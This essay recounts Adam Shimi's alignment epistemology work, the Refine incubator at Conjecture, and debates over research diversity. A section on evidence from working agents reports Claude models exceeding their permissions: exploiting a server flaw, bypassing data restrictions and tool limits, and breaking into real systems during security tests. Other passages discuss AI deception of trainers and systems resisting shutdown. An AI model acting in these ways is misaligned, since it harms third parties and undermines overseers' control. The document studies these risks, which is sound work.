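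Such a comparison is meant to show where an argument could fail. Shimi suggested that people might choose goals in a way that aims at the spikes, that the spikes might be broader among the goals people would realistically choose, or that only small rearrangements of a goal should count. The last possibility seems the most serious. In the fork example, the safe goals are rare, but small changes don't make them unsafe. If being switched off is worth 10 and the other outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1, changing every value by up to 3 leaves "off" on top. Swapping the 10 with the 1 is a much bigger change than the noise in smoothed analysis. So the theorems support the claim that a goal picked blindly would be dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence about a careful attempt that narrowly misses.

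Shimi's second example is Goodhart's law, the general form of Wentworth's warning about proxies. The law seems to presuppose a fixed true objective, whereas human values change. Shimi answered with a standard argument from computer science, that if the easier of two problems is impossible, so is the harder one. If it is already too hard to achieve a fixed objective, it is also too hard to achieve one that changes. Shimi admitted that people dispute whether a changing objective is harder, but thought this was what they should be arguing about.

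The third is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a system's competence does not determine its goals. Shimi compared it to the "barriers" around P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. The barriers are proofs that certain techniques can't settle the question alone. The thesis similarly blocks the argument that a competent AI would work out what people meant and therefore do it, since understanding what people want is different from caring about it. Minor exceptions, such as goals that take some competence to have, don't remove the barrier. The comparison makes the thesis look slightly stronger than it is, because the barriers in complexity theory are theorems and the thesis is a philosophical argument.

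### Case studies

Shimi then analyzed individual pieces of research in a series of posts, *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*, to identify the steps each one relied on and how each step could fail.

One case was the programme Wentworth had proposed in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem states what kind of agent a process such as evolution, training or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments. The coherence arguments Shah criticized are an example. Shimi noticed that the existing theorems constrain only behaviour, while Wentworth wanted constraints on structure, for instance that an agent must contain a separate model of the world. Structural results would be valuable because they would tell researchers something about how the technology will work inside, which would partly make up for not having it yet.

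Shimi found several weak points in structural theorems. Training could always produce some odd agent that does well without the predicted structure, so a theorem can only describe most successful agents, and a critic could then show that training easily finds the exceptions. The theorem might also describe a selection process that differs from real training in ways that matter. Assuming a wider range of environments makes a theorem easier to prove but harder to apply, since the real setting must then contain all that variety. Shimi thought that most attempts to apply theorems to the world go wrong at the last step, interpreting the conclusion for a real system, and had no method to offer for it. The formulas of March 2021 had failed in a similar way, by being precise about something nobody yet understood well enough.

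Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, had argued that every alignment proposal involves trade-offs between safety and capability, so critics shouldn't reject a proposal just for having one. For example, some testing in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) helps a team build a better system, but beyond a certain point more testing only adds safety and takes time. Byrnes supported the claim with a list of examples. Shimi read the list charitably, since examples seem a poor way to show that something is unavoidable. On Shimi's reading, the examples were places where a trade-off could arise in any proposal, and the argument depended on the unstated step that at least one of them must arise in each.

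To test that step, Shimi used a method from the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, who recommends alternating between trying to prove that something is impossible and trying to do it. For sandbox testing, this means looking for a project in which everyone agrees that no further testing is worthwhile, and asking what would have to be true for them to agree. The method improves the argument but doesn't turn it into a proof, because nobody can define "safety" or "capability" precisely enough.

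The third case study came out of conversations with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an alignment organization that runs experiments. Shlegeris started from a technique, adversarial training, whereas Shimi had expected Redwood to start from a danger, such as deception, and study a small version of it. In adversarial training, one model searches for inputs that make another misbehave, and an overseer judges the responses. No existing model could play the adversary or the overseer well enough for the version Redwood had in mind, so people filled both roles. Staff looked for prompts that would get a language model to write a continuation in which someone was injured, and hired labellers judged the continuations. Redwood trained a classifier on those judgements, used it to throw out bad continuations, and then trained a model to produce acceptable ones directly.

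If such a project fails, the researchers have found a difficulty that would remain even with better models. For example, researchers testing debate, in which two debaters try to convince a judge, used only humans and still found a dishonest strategy that the honest side struggled to answer. If the project succeeds, the researchers have practised a part of the technique that someone will eventually have to build. Shimi usually ended these posts with ways to break the strategy but had trouble finding any here, apart from a bad choice of technique, which the post didn't cover. But if success and failure both count as progress, the experiments give a team little reason to drop a technique that won't work. A commenter similarly worried that a group could keep trying variations on the same not-quite-right idea.

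### Epistemological vigilance

In early 2022 Shimi spent two months studying how scientists have produced knowledge, and described the work in a sequence of seven posts, *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*. The topics included the role of analogy in the origins of thermodynamics, more active ways of testing a hypothesis, and books such as Paul Feyerabend's *Against Method*. In *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy* (2022), Shimi complained that the philosophers of science Karl Popper, Thomas Kuhn and even the self-described anarchist Feyerabend looked for a few simple rules to apply everywhere, and so missed much of what can be learned from the history of science.

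Shimi found a more useful idea in French sociology. In *Le métier de sociologue*, Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron call for "epistemological vigilance", a term they took from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. It means constantly exposing the assumptions behind one's concepts and methods. A researcher who lacks it might ask children to sort their games into three preset categories, then take the result as confirmation that the categories are real. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), Shimi listed six assumptions that make research easier in other fields but that alignment may not be able to rely on.

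- Boundedness. Engineers know roughly how much force a bridge must withstand, and cryptographers assume an attacker with limited computing power. Nobody knows a useful limit on how strongly a future AI system could act on the world. Shimi would accept a solution that needs no limit, evidence for a real one, or a way to enforce one, but not a limit assumed because it makes the proof work.
- Direct access. People who study fluids can experiment on fluids. Alignment researchers didn't have the systems they worried about, though geologists and archaeologists also manage without direct access to past events.
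- Iteration. Parts of the Apollo rockets broke constantly in testing, and engineers fixed them until they stopped breaking. A catastrophe caused by AI may not allow a second attempt.
- Relaxed ergodicity. Physicists can often predict a gas by averaging over what its molecules could do now. A powerful optimizer brings about states that would otherwise be very unlikely, so averages over present behaviour can mislead.
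- Closedness. Scientists isolate a phenomenon to study it. A capable system may use whatever the model of it left out, as hackers do when they extract secrets from a processor's power consumption.
- Newtonian reactions. Push an object and it moves predictably. Block some of a cancer's signalling pathways, and the cancer may adapt and grow through the others. An AI system that learns to deceive its trainers would be reacting to correction in a similar way.

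Some of these failures make others worse. Researchers without direct access to advanced systems might wait to study them until they exist, but that only works if mistakes are survivable. Without a bound on a system's power, nobody can say how bad the first mistake would be. Shimi pointed out that other fields deal with each problem separately, and that only alignment has all six at once. The post asked readers only to consider the assumptions, not to reject them, but an appendix gave Conjecture's view that all six fail by default.

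Robert Kirk, a commenter, asked what "Newtonian" was supposed to exclude. It could be the idea that AI and its surroundings form a complex system whose reactions are hard to predict. It could also be the narrower idea that strong optimization will find any path left open, so blocking some paths is useless, or even harmful if the remaining ones are worse. Shimi answered that the first description pointed at the same thing, though in a confusing way, and defined the assumption as being able to predict an intervention's result without understanding the mechanism in detail. Kirk suggested "simple" or "predictable dynamics" instead. His distinction matters more than the name because the two readings call for different precautions. Better models and wider safety margins help with a complex system such as the weather, but an optimizer may find a way around both.

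Boundedness drew the most substantive objection. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* was optimistic because engineers have already optimized the world a great deal, and thought it far from certain that a superintelligence could do things humans cannot. Another replied that speed would be enough if a system could work out within a year or two what humans would take a century to discover and defend against.

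### Does alignment need unusual methods?

Adam Shai, then an experimental neuroscientist, doubted that Shimi's strategies differ much from ordinary science. Neuroscientists have brains to study, but they often don't know which question to ask next, and they take inspiration from philosophy, simple models or even a result's aesthetic appeal. They also argue about whether their laboratory tasks reveal anything about how the brain works. Shimi agreed that nearly every field uses more than prediction and testing, but suggested that alignment research is more like trying to cure a human neurological disease with access only to the brains of our distant evolutionary ancestors.

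A former cosmologist added that research on the very early universe has the same problem, since nobody can experiment on it and theorists have to extrapolate far beyond what they can trust. That supports Shai's point that alignment isn't unique, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to borrow a solution. The commenter had mostly seen cosmologists rely on personal intuition and make little effort to resolve their disagreements. A philosopher of science later went further, arguing that alignment looks exceptional mainly to people who work on it, that theory has often come before observation, and that philosophy offers no way to avoid empirical work. Shimi had already granted much of this by denying that alignment is a "special snowflake". The remaining disagreement is about how much there is to gain from studying methods.

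Koen Holtman, an independent researcher with a background in formal methods (the use of mathematics to specify and verify software), thought Shimi had described engineering wrongly. Modern engineers calculate whether a bridge will stand rather than finding out by tinkering, and they choose designs that are easy to analyse. Holtman wanted alignment researchers to do the same, by defining safety properties mathematically and designing agents that provably have them.

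Shimi replied that people built bridges by trial and error for thousands of years before they had the science for such calculations, so alignment is even further from being able to use Holtman's strategy. Formal methods also seemed to him far too slow and weak. He said that researchers took two years to verify a compiler that doesn't even cover all of the C programming language, and that specifying alignment would be about as hard as proving that P and NP differ. Holtman answered that nobody has to specify all human values. Researchers can define limited properties, such as an agent not learning to avoid interruption, and prove them without committing to a particular learning algorithm. This answers the complaint about specification well and partly gets around the lack of a real system to study. But someone still has to show that the real system fits the mathematical model, which Shimi had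 been unable to do for selection theorems.

### Evidence from working agents

Much of the 2021 argument depended on there being nothing to observe, which is no longer true. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal effects, in which the company's AI model, Claude, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of one of its own tools. Anthropic also published case studies in 2026 of agents that altered records or hid a change to code, to give "otherwise-abstract threat models" concrete examples that others can measure.

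A more serious set of cases shows that researchers can also apply the ordinary scientific strategy of prediction and test to misbehaviour in a working AI system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. To test whether the models attacked because they believed the instructions, researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and ran Claude Mythos 5 on it. Anthropic reports that the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. So the false instructions don't seem to be the whole explanation, although a model can consider harm more likely and still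 think it is probably in a simulation.

Iteration also looks more promising than it did to Shimi. In 2025 Anthropic hypothesised, without certainty, that developers who repeatedly catch and correct misalignment are very likely to end up with an aligned model. Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current strategies seemed sufficient, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, now puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–8%, down from 40–50%. The article's own view is that some of the biggest problems remain.

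The main reply is that evidence from present systems may not carry over to far more capable ones. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two neural networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently in new situations. They conclude that testing alone can't assure anyone that a widely used general system is safe. Greater capability also creates a new situation, because a system that people can easily shut down has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, and nobody can safely test what it would do once it could resist. A weaker system might try to resist too early and give a warning, but it may not.

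Critics say this reply tends to be one-sided, because if bad behaviour in today's models is alarming, good behaviour should be reassuring. That seems right, though one break-in shows that current training doesn't reliably prevent break-ins, while a good record is reassuring about future systems only as far as they resemble present ones. In terms of Shimi's list, researchers now have direct access to misbehaving agents, and iteration has worked so far because the mistakes did little harm. The assumption of relaxed ergodicity, that future behaviour will resemble an average over what systems do now, is as uncertain as before.

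Even direct access has limits. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four break-ins. It missed the fourth because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Claude didn't try to hide what it had done in any of them, which presumably made them easier to find, so the same search would be much weaker evidence about a model that tried to hide its actions.

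## Conjecture and the Refine incubator, 2022

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture, a London start-up for alignment research, in April 2022. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a collective that trained and released open language models, or had been independent researchers like Shimi. The founders had raised venture capital and planned to sell products, because they thought a for-profit company could grow quickly and still leave its researchers free. They expected the first human-level AI to come from existing machine-learning methods. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page lists three initial research directions: finding new ways to reason about large language models, working out what happens inside them, and studying the history and philosophy of alignment.

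Shimi led the epistemology team, which worked on the last of these. Shimi was also to manage both independent researchers with outside funding and an incubator for new ones. The incubator, Refine, put Shimi's ideas about method into practice. If alignment researchers can't rely on the usual ways of producing knowledge, the field needs people who will try other ways.

### The case for many approaches

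The day after Conjecture's announcement, Shimi wrote in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), "I wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal." Shimi still thought the field was making progress, because scientists seldom solve a hard problem with one clearly correct idea. More often, several people propose ideas that are partly wrong, and others keep the parts that work. For example, Copernicus's model of the heavens at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. The title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied a friend's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction".

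Shimi argued for variety because each researcher is good at finding certain kinds of evidence, and working from a single angle yields less and less evidence. For example, Einstein was a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré but better at noticing what known physics already implied. So wanting ten copies of the best alignment researcher would be a mistake. Shimi had doubts about every existing approach, including Turner's theorems, but wanted more work on all of them.

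A commenter supported the aim but pointed out that a lot of ideas that looked like garbage at the time really were garbage, and asked whether the productive ones had had anything recognizable in common. This is the weak point of the historical argument, because people mostly remember the mistakes that proved productive. The commenter also worried that people who aim for variety may give up careful thinking too early, and noted that a wrong idea that happens to solve some other problem doesn't help with alignment. Another commenter wanted at least a few people to try to prove that alignment is impossible, and Shimi was open to that.

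People working on different versions of alignment need some way to tell whether they are still working on the same problem. Shimi proposed "unbounded atomic optimization" for this purpose in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022). He uses "optimization" roughly as Flint does, to mean pushing the world towards a set of target states. It is unbounded if nobody knows its limit, and atomic (a term from distributed computing) if nobody can in practice interrupt it. An AI system might be impossible to stop because it acts too fast, or because the whole economy depends on it and everyone would have to agree to turn it off.

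Shimi gives the example of a system told to make 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice the current number. The target is modest, but the system must reach it with near certainty and never fall short afterwards. A powerful enough system will put its spare effort into guaranteeing production, and the best way to do that may be to rebuild the Earth so that nothing, including people, can interfere.

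Researchers make the problem concrete by specifying what does the optimizing. Most of the field studies neural networks trained by current methods. Byrnes assumes learning algorithms like those in the human brain, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumed in its early work a hand-written program that improves itself, and Andrew Critch studies the economy as a whole. A newcomer can look for an assumption that nobody has tried. Shimi warned that some assumptions make the problem too easy or replace it with another one, as when people solve an ordinary machine-learning task and call it alignment.

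Shimi also used the abstraction to answer sceptics who dismiss AI risk because one scenario seems far-fetched, arguing that the general danger is at least as probable as any single version of it. That is true, but it doesn't show that the danger is probable. Shimi granted that unbounded atomic optimization leads to catastrophe only under further conditions, such as a badly specified target.

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi asked why so few people were producing new approaches. Epistemological vigilance gave reason to expect alignment to be hard, and no existing approach looked like a full solution. But almost every training programme relied on established researchers as mentors, and newcomers absorbed their mentors' way of seeing the problem. Other newcomers believed, mistakenly in Shimi's view, that they had to read all the previous literature, master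 mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. People who started alone got almost no feedback, because most feedback comes from other researchers and beginners don't know any.

### How Refine worked

Shimi modelled Refine on start-up incubators such as Y Combinator. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for the first cohort, which ran from August to October 2022. It began in France for administrative reasons and then moved to Conjecture's London office. The programme covered fellows' travel and housing and paid them a stipend, advertised at about $3,000 a month after tax.

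Shimi's first criterion for choosing fellows was that they be "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for founders who keep finding new ways round an obstacle. The second was access to unusual ideas, and the last was understanding of alignment. Shimi thought that experience in the field could be a drawback, because it narrows the range of ideas that seem sensible. The five fellows were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

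Before the program began, the fellows read posts by five researchers with very different views of the problem, among them Critch, Wentworth and Soares. They spent the first week on the history and philosophy of science and the second on how alignment research produces knowledge. For the remaining ten weeks, each fellow repeatedly proposed an idea and discussed with Shimi what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. The fellow then followed any promising direction the discussion had opened up or, if there was none, wrote the idea up and started on another.

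Shimi was the only mentor. The plan was to use a generalist who could see value and problems in almost any approach, so that fellows wouldn't inherit a specialist's assumptions. This can only have worked in part, since much of the reading for the first two weeks was Shimi's own work, including the posts on productive mistakes, epistemological vigilance and unbounded atomic optimization. Shimi worried that constant judgement would wear the fellows down, and so planned to evaluate them only at selection and after the programme. Byrnes, Kosoy, Wentworth and two other established researchers agreed to look at some of the results and say whether they found them exciting.

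To get the fellows outside feedback, Shimi held blog post days on which they had to publish something. In *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*, Shimi wrote that the fellows were still focusing on generating ideas and would work harder in October on making those ideas understandable.

The fellows published about 25 posts, some of which appear on the AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page. Chin's *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem* raised an idea close to what Holtman had urged on Shimi the year before. Bricman wrote about testing alignment proposals against a range of risk scenarios and, in *Representational Tethers*, about tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones, a subject close to Wentworth's work on whether AI systems will form the same abstractions as people. Other posts came from fellows learning the field, such as Chin's *I missed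 the crux of the alignment problem the whole time* and *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*. The subjects were not far from what the field already discussed, though a new angle on a familiar question can still be useful.

### The retrospective

Shimi came to much the same view in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (November 2022). Refine had aimed to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and Shimi scored it "0/5" by that standard. Two fellows were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established ones. Of the other three, one was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (recruiting and training people for alignment work), and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly.

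Shimi was happy with many of the other results. All five fellows said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that by the end the fellows understood the problem deeply. Shimi gave this praise extra weight because alignment researchers are usually critical. Other researchers gave negative feedback. It is hard to say how much of the fellows' understanding was due to Refine, since some of them had already been working in the field.

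Shimi attributed the failure to not having optimized for the aim, starting with where Refine advertised. Notices on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups drew similar applicants, with no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. Shimi also thought Refine should have selected much harder for people who wanted to start conceptual work immediately, could cope with the emotional and financial strain of independent research, had ideas of their own, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Most of the fellows did well on these criteria, but each needed to improve on at least one.

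The teaching had gone wrong too. The fellows had mostly discussed Shimi's two frameworks and received comments on their ideas. Shimi now thought they should first have surveyed current research, looked for flaws in existing models of alignment, and done exercises such as working out how a piece of research would lead to a solution. Because they picked up this background only gradually, much of the mentoring went into translating their ideas into something relevant. In April Shimi had planned to spend the whole first month on models of the problem and existing approaches, but the July plan cut this to two weeks.

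Better advertising and teaching might have made a second cohort more successful, but Shimi no longer thought creating new researchers was the right aim, because it left them to work out what would solve alignment. That might make sense if there were plenty of time, or if Shimi had no ideas about the question, but answering it was the epistemology team's job. Shimi also claimed to be doing a worse job than most of the field-builders they knew.

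Shimi's other reason was that SERI MATS, now called MATS, was scaling conceptual alignment research very well. MATS places newcomers with established researchers, and in July Shimi had criticized it for training people to work on existing agendas. When a commenter on the retrospective made the same point, Shimi replied that MATS seemed to be starting to give participants a broader view of the field. Shimi had also shared ideas about productive mistakes with its organizers, and expected a future MATS programme to include them. Few such programmes had existed when Shimi conceived of Refine, and none had been in person for people outside America. Shimi granted that MATS probably wouldn't reach people with very different backgrounds, so it was a good substitute only if radically new agendas were no longer the aim.

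Conjecture continued to support training by hosting MATS in London. In October 2022, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended $457,380 for office space and operations there. It recommended another $245,000 in April 2023, listed under *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*. Shimi returned to the epistemology team. By then, Conjecture was moving to a new agenda, "cognitive emulation", which aims to build AI systems that reason in human-like ways and have limited abilities. By mid-2023, Shimi had moved on to other projects.

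### Was the standard too high?

In June 2023 two anonymous critics of Conjecture wrote that Refine didn't seem to have achieved its goals. They based this judgment on Shimi's own retrospective, so it isn't independent evidence. They also wrote that all of Conjecture's public research together would not make a good workshop paper. Conjecture called the piece one-sided but agreed that its own output had been weak. One reader objected that it is unfair to judge a group by its early results if it is trying many risky ideas in search of a rare success. Shah replied that funders still need some reason to expect a success.

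Collman, who had worked with Shimi on goal-directedness and so was not a detached observer, later judged Refine more favourably than Shimi did. He argued that even if the organizers do everything right, very few people will find a truly new direction, and that success usually means a variation on an existing one. If a perfectly run programme gave each of five fellows a 10% chance of a radically new agenda, all five would still fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Refine's result is therefore weak evidence against its design, and no evidence for it. Collman also thought three months was clearly too short, but that a longer programme would be demanding to run. Another commenter preferred to ask whether established researchers think the fellows are on their way to promising new directions, which someone could judge much sooner.

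Roman Leventov, an independent researcher, thought the aim itself was mistaken. In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), Leventov approvingly cited Shimi's list of epistemic difficulties and asked MATS to teach much more philosophy of science. But in the discussion that followed, Leventov put the best number of conceptual approaches at five to seven, or even fewer, given how little time and money there is. Leventov argued that developers will have to apply several approaches to the same system, each capturing some of the complexity of human values, but that three or four sound ones should capture nearly all of it. Leventov also argued that approaches with momentum are the most likely to be used.

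This works only if the approaches fail in different places. Three approaches that each cover 70% of what matters together cover about 97% if their gaps are independent, but only 70% if they all have the same gap. Shimi feared that newcomers who all learn from the same few mentors would share a gap. Leventov was also counting safeguards to build into a system, whereas Shimi wanted many approaches partly to find out what the problem is, and most of those would never become safeguards. A director of MATS took a position in between, seeing some chance that alignment needs radically new ideas but saying that MATS did not try to maximize originality.

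### Support for new approaches since Refine

Funders have mostly moved the other way. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, based on 31 interviews from 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues of MATS wrote that funders of independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few existing directions rather than "a profusion of speculative new agendas". A MATS organizer acknowledged that newcomers who want to do theoretical work can find few mentors, jobs or grants.

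Collman objected to taking the field's current needs as a guide. He imagined a field with 10,000 people studying the insides of neural networks and ten working on the theory of agents. The larger group would have nearly all the jobs, money and concrete project ideas, and most of its members would call their direction the most promising, but this would not show that the next newcomer should join them. Another commenter wanted funders to give talented young people up to three years to think about the problem from scratch. The MATS organizer doubted that money would be enough without mentors and useful feedback, and suggested doctoral programmes, which offer several years of fairly secure funding. Collman replied that very few of the available supervisors work on the core problems, and that the pressure to publish steers students towards smaller questions.

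MATS still focuses on what employers need. Ryan Kidd of MATS said on the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains in field-building come from "amplifiers", roughly, people who help research teams grow by managing and communicating. In late 2025 MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about how to prepare candidates for jobs.

Some programs support theoretical work. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* offered researchers six weeks in London in January and February to work on mathematical approaches to alignment, with a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000. It was half as long as Refine, and residents worked with established mentors, the arrangement Shimi had tried to avoid. A month-long seminar near Prague aims to give newcomers a deep understanding of the problem, and its organizers complain, much as Shimi did in 2022, that the field systematically neglects the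 search for a solution.
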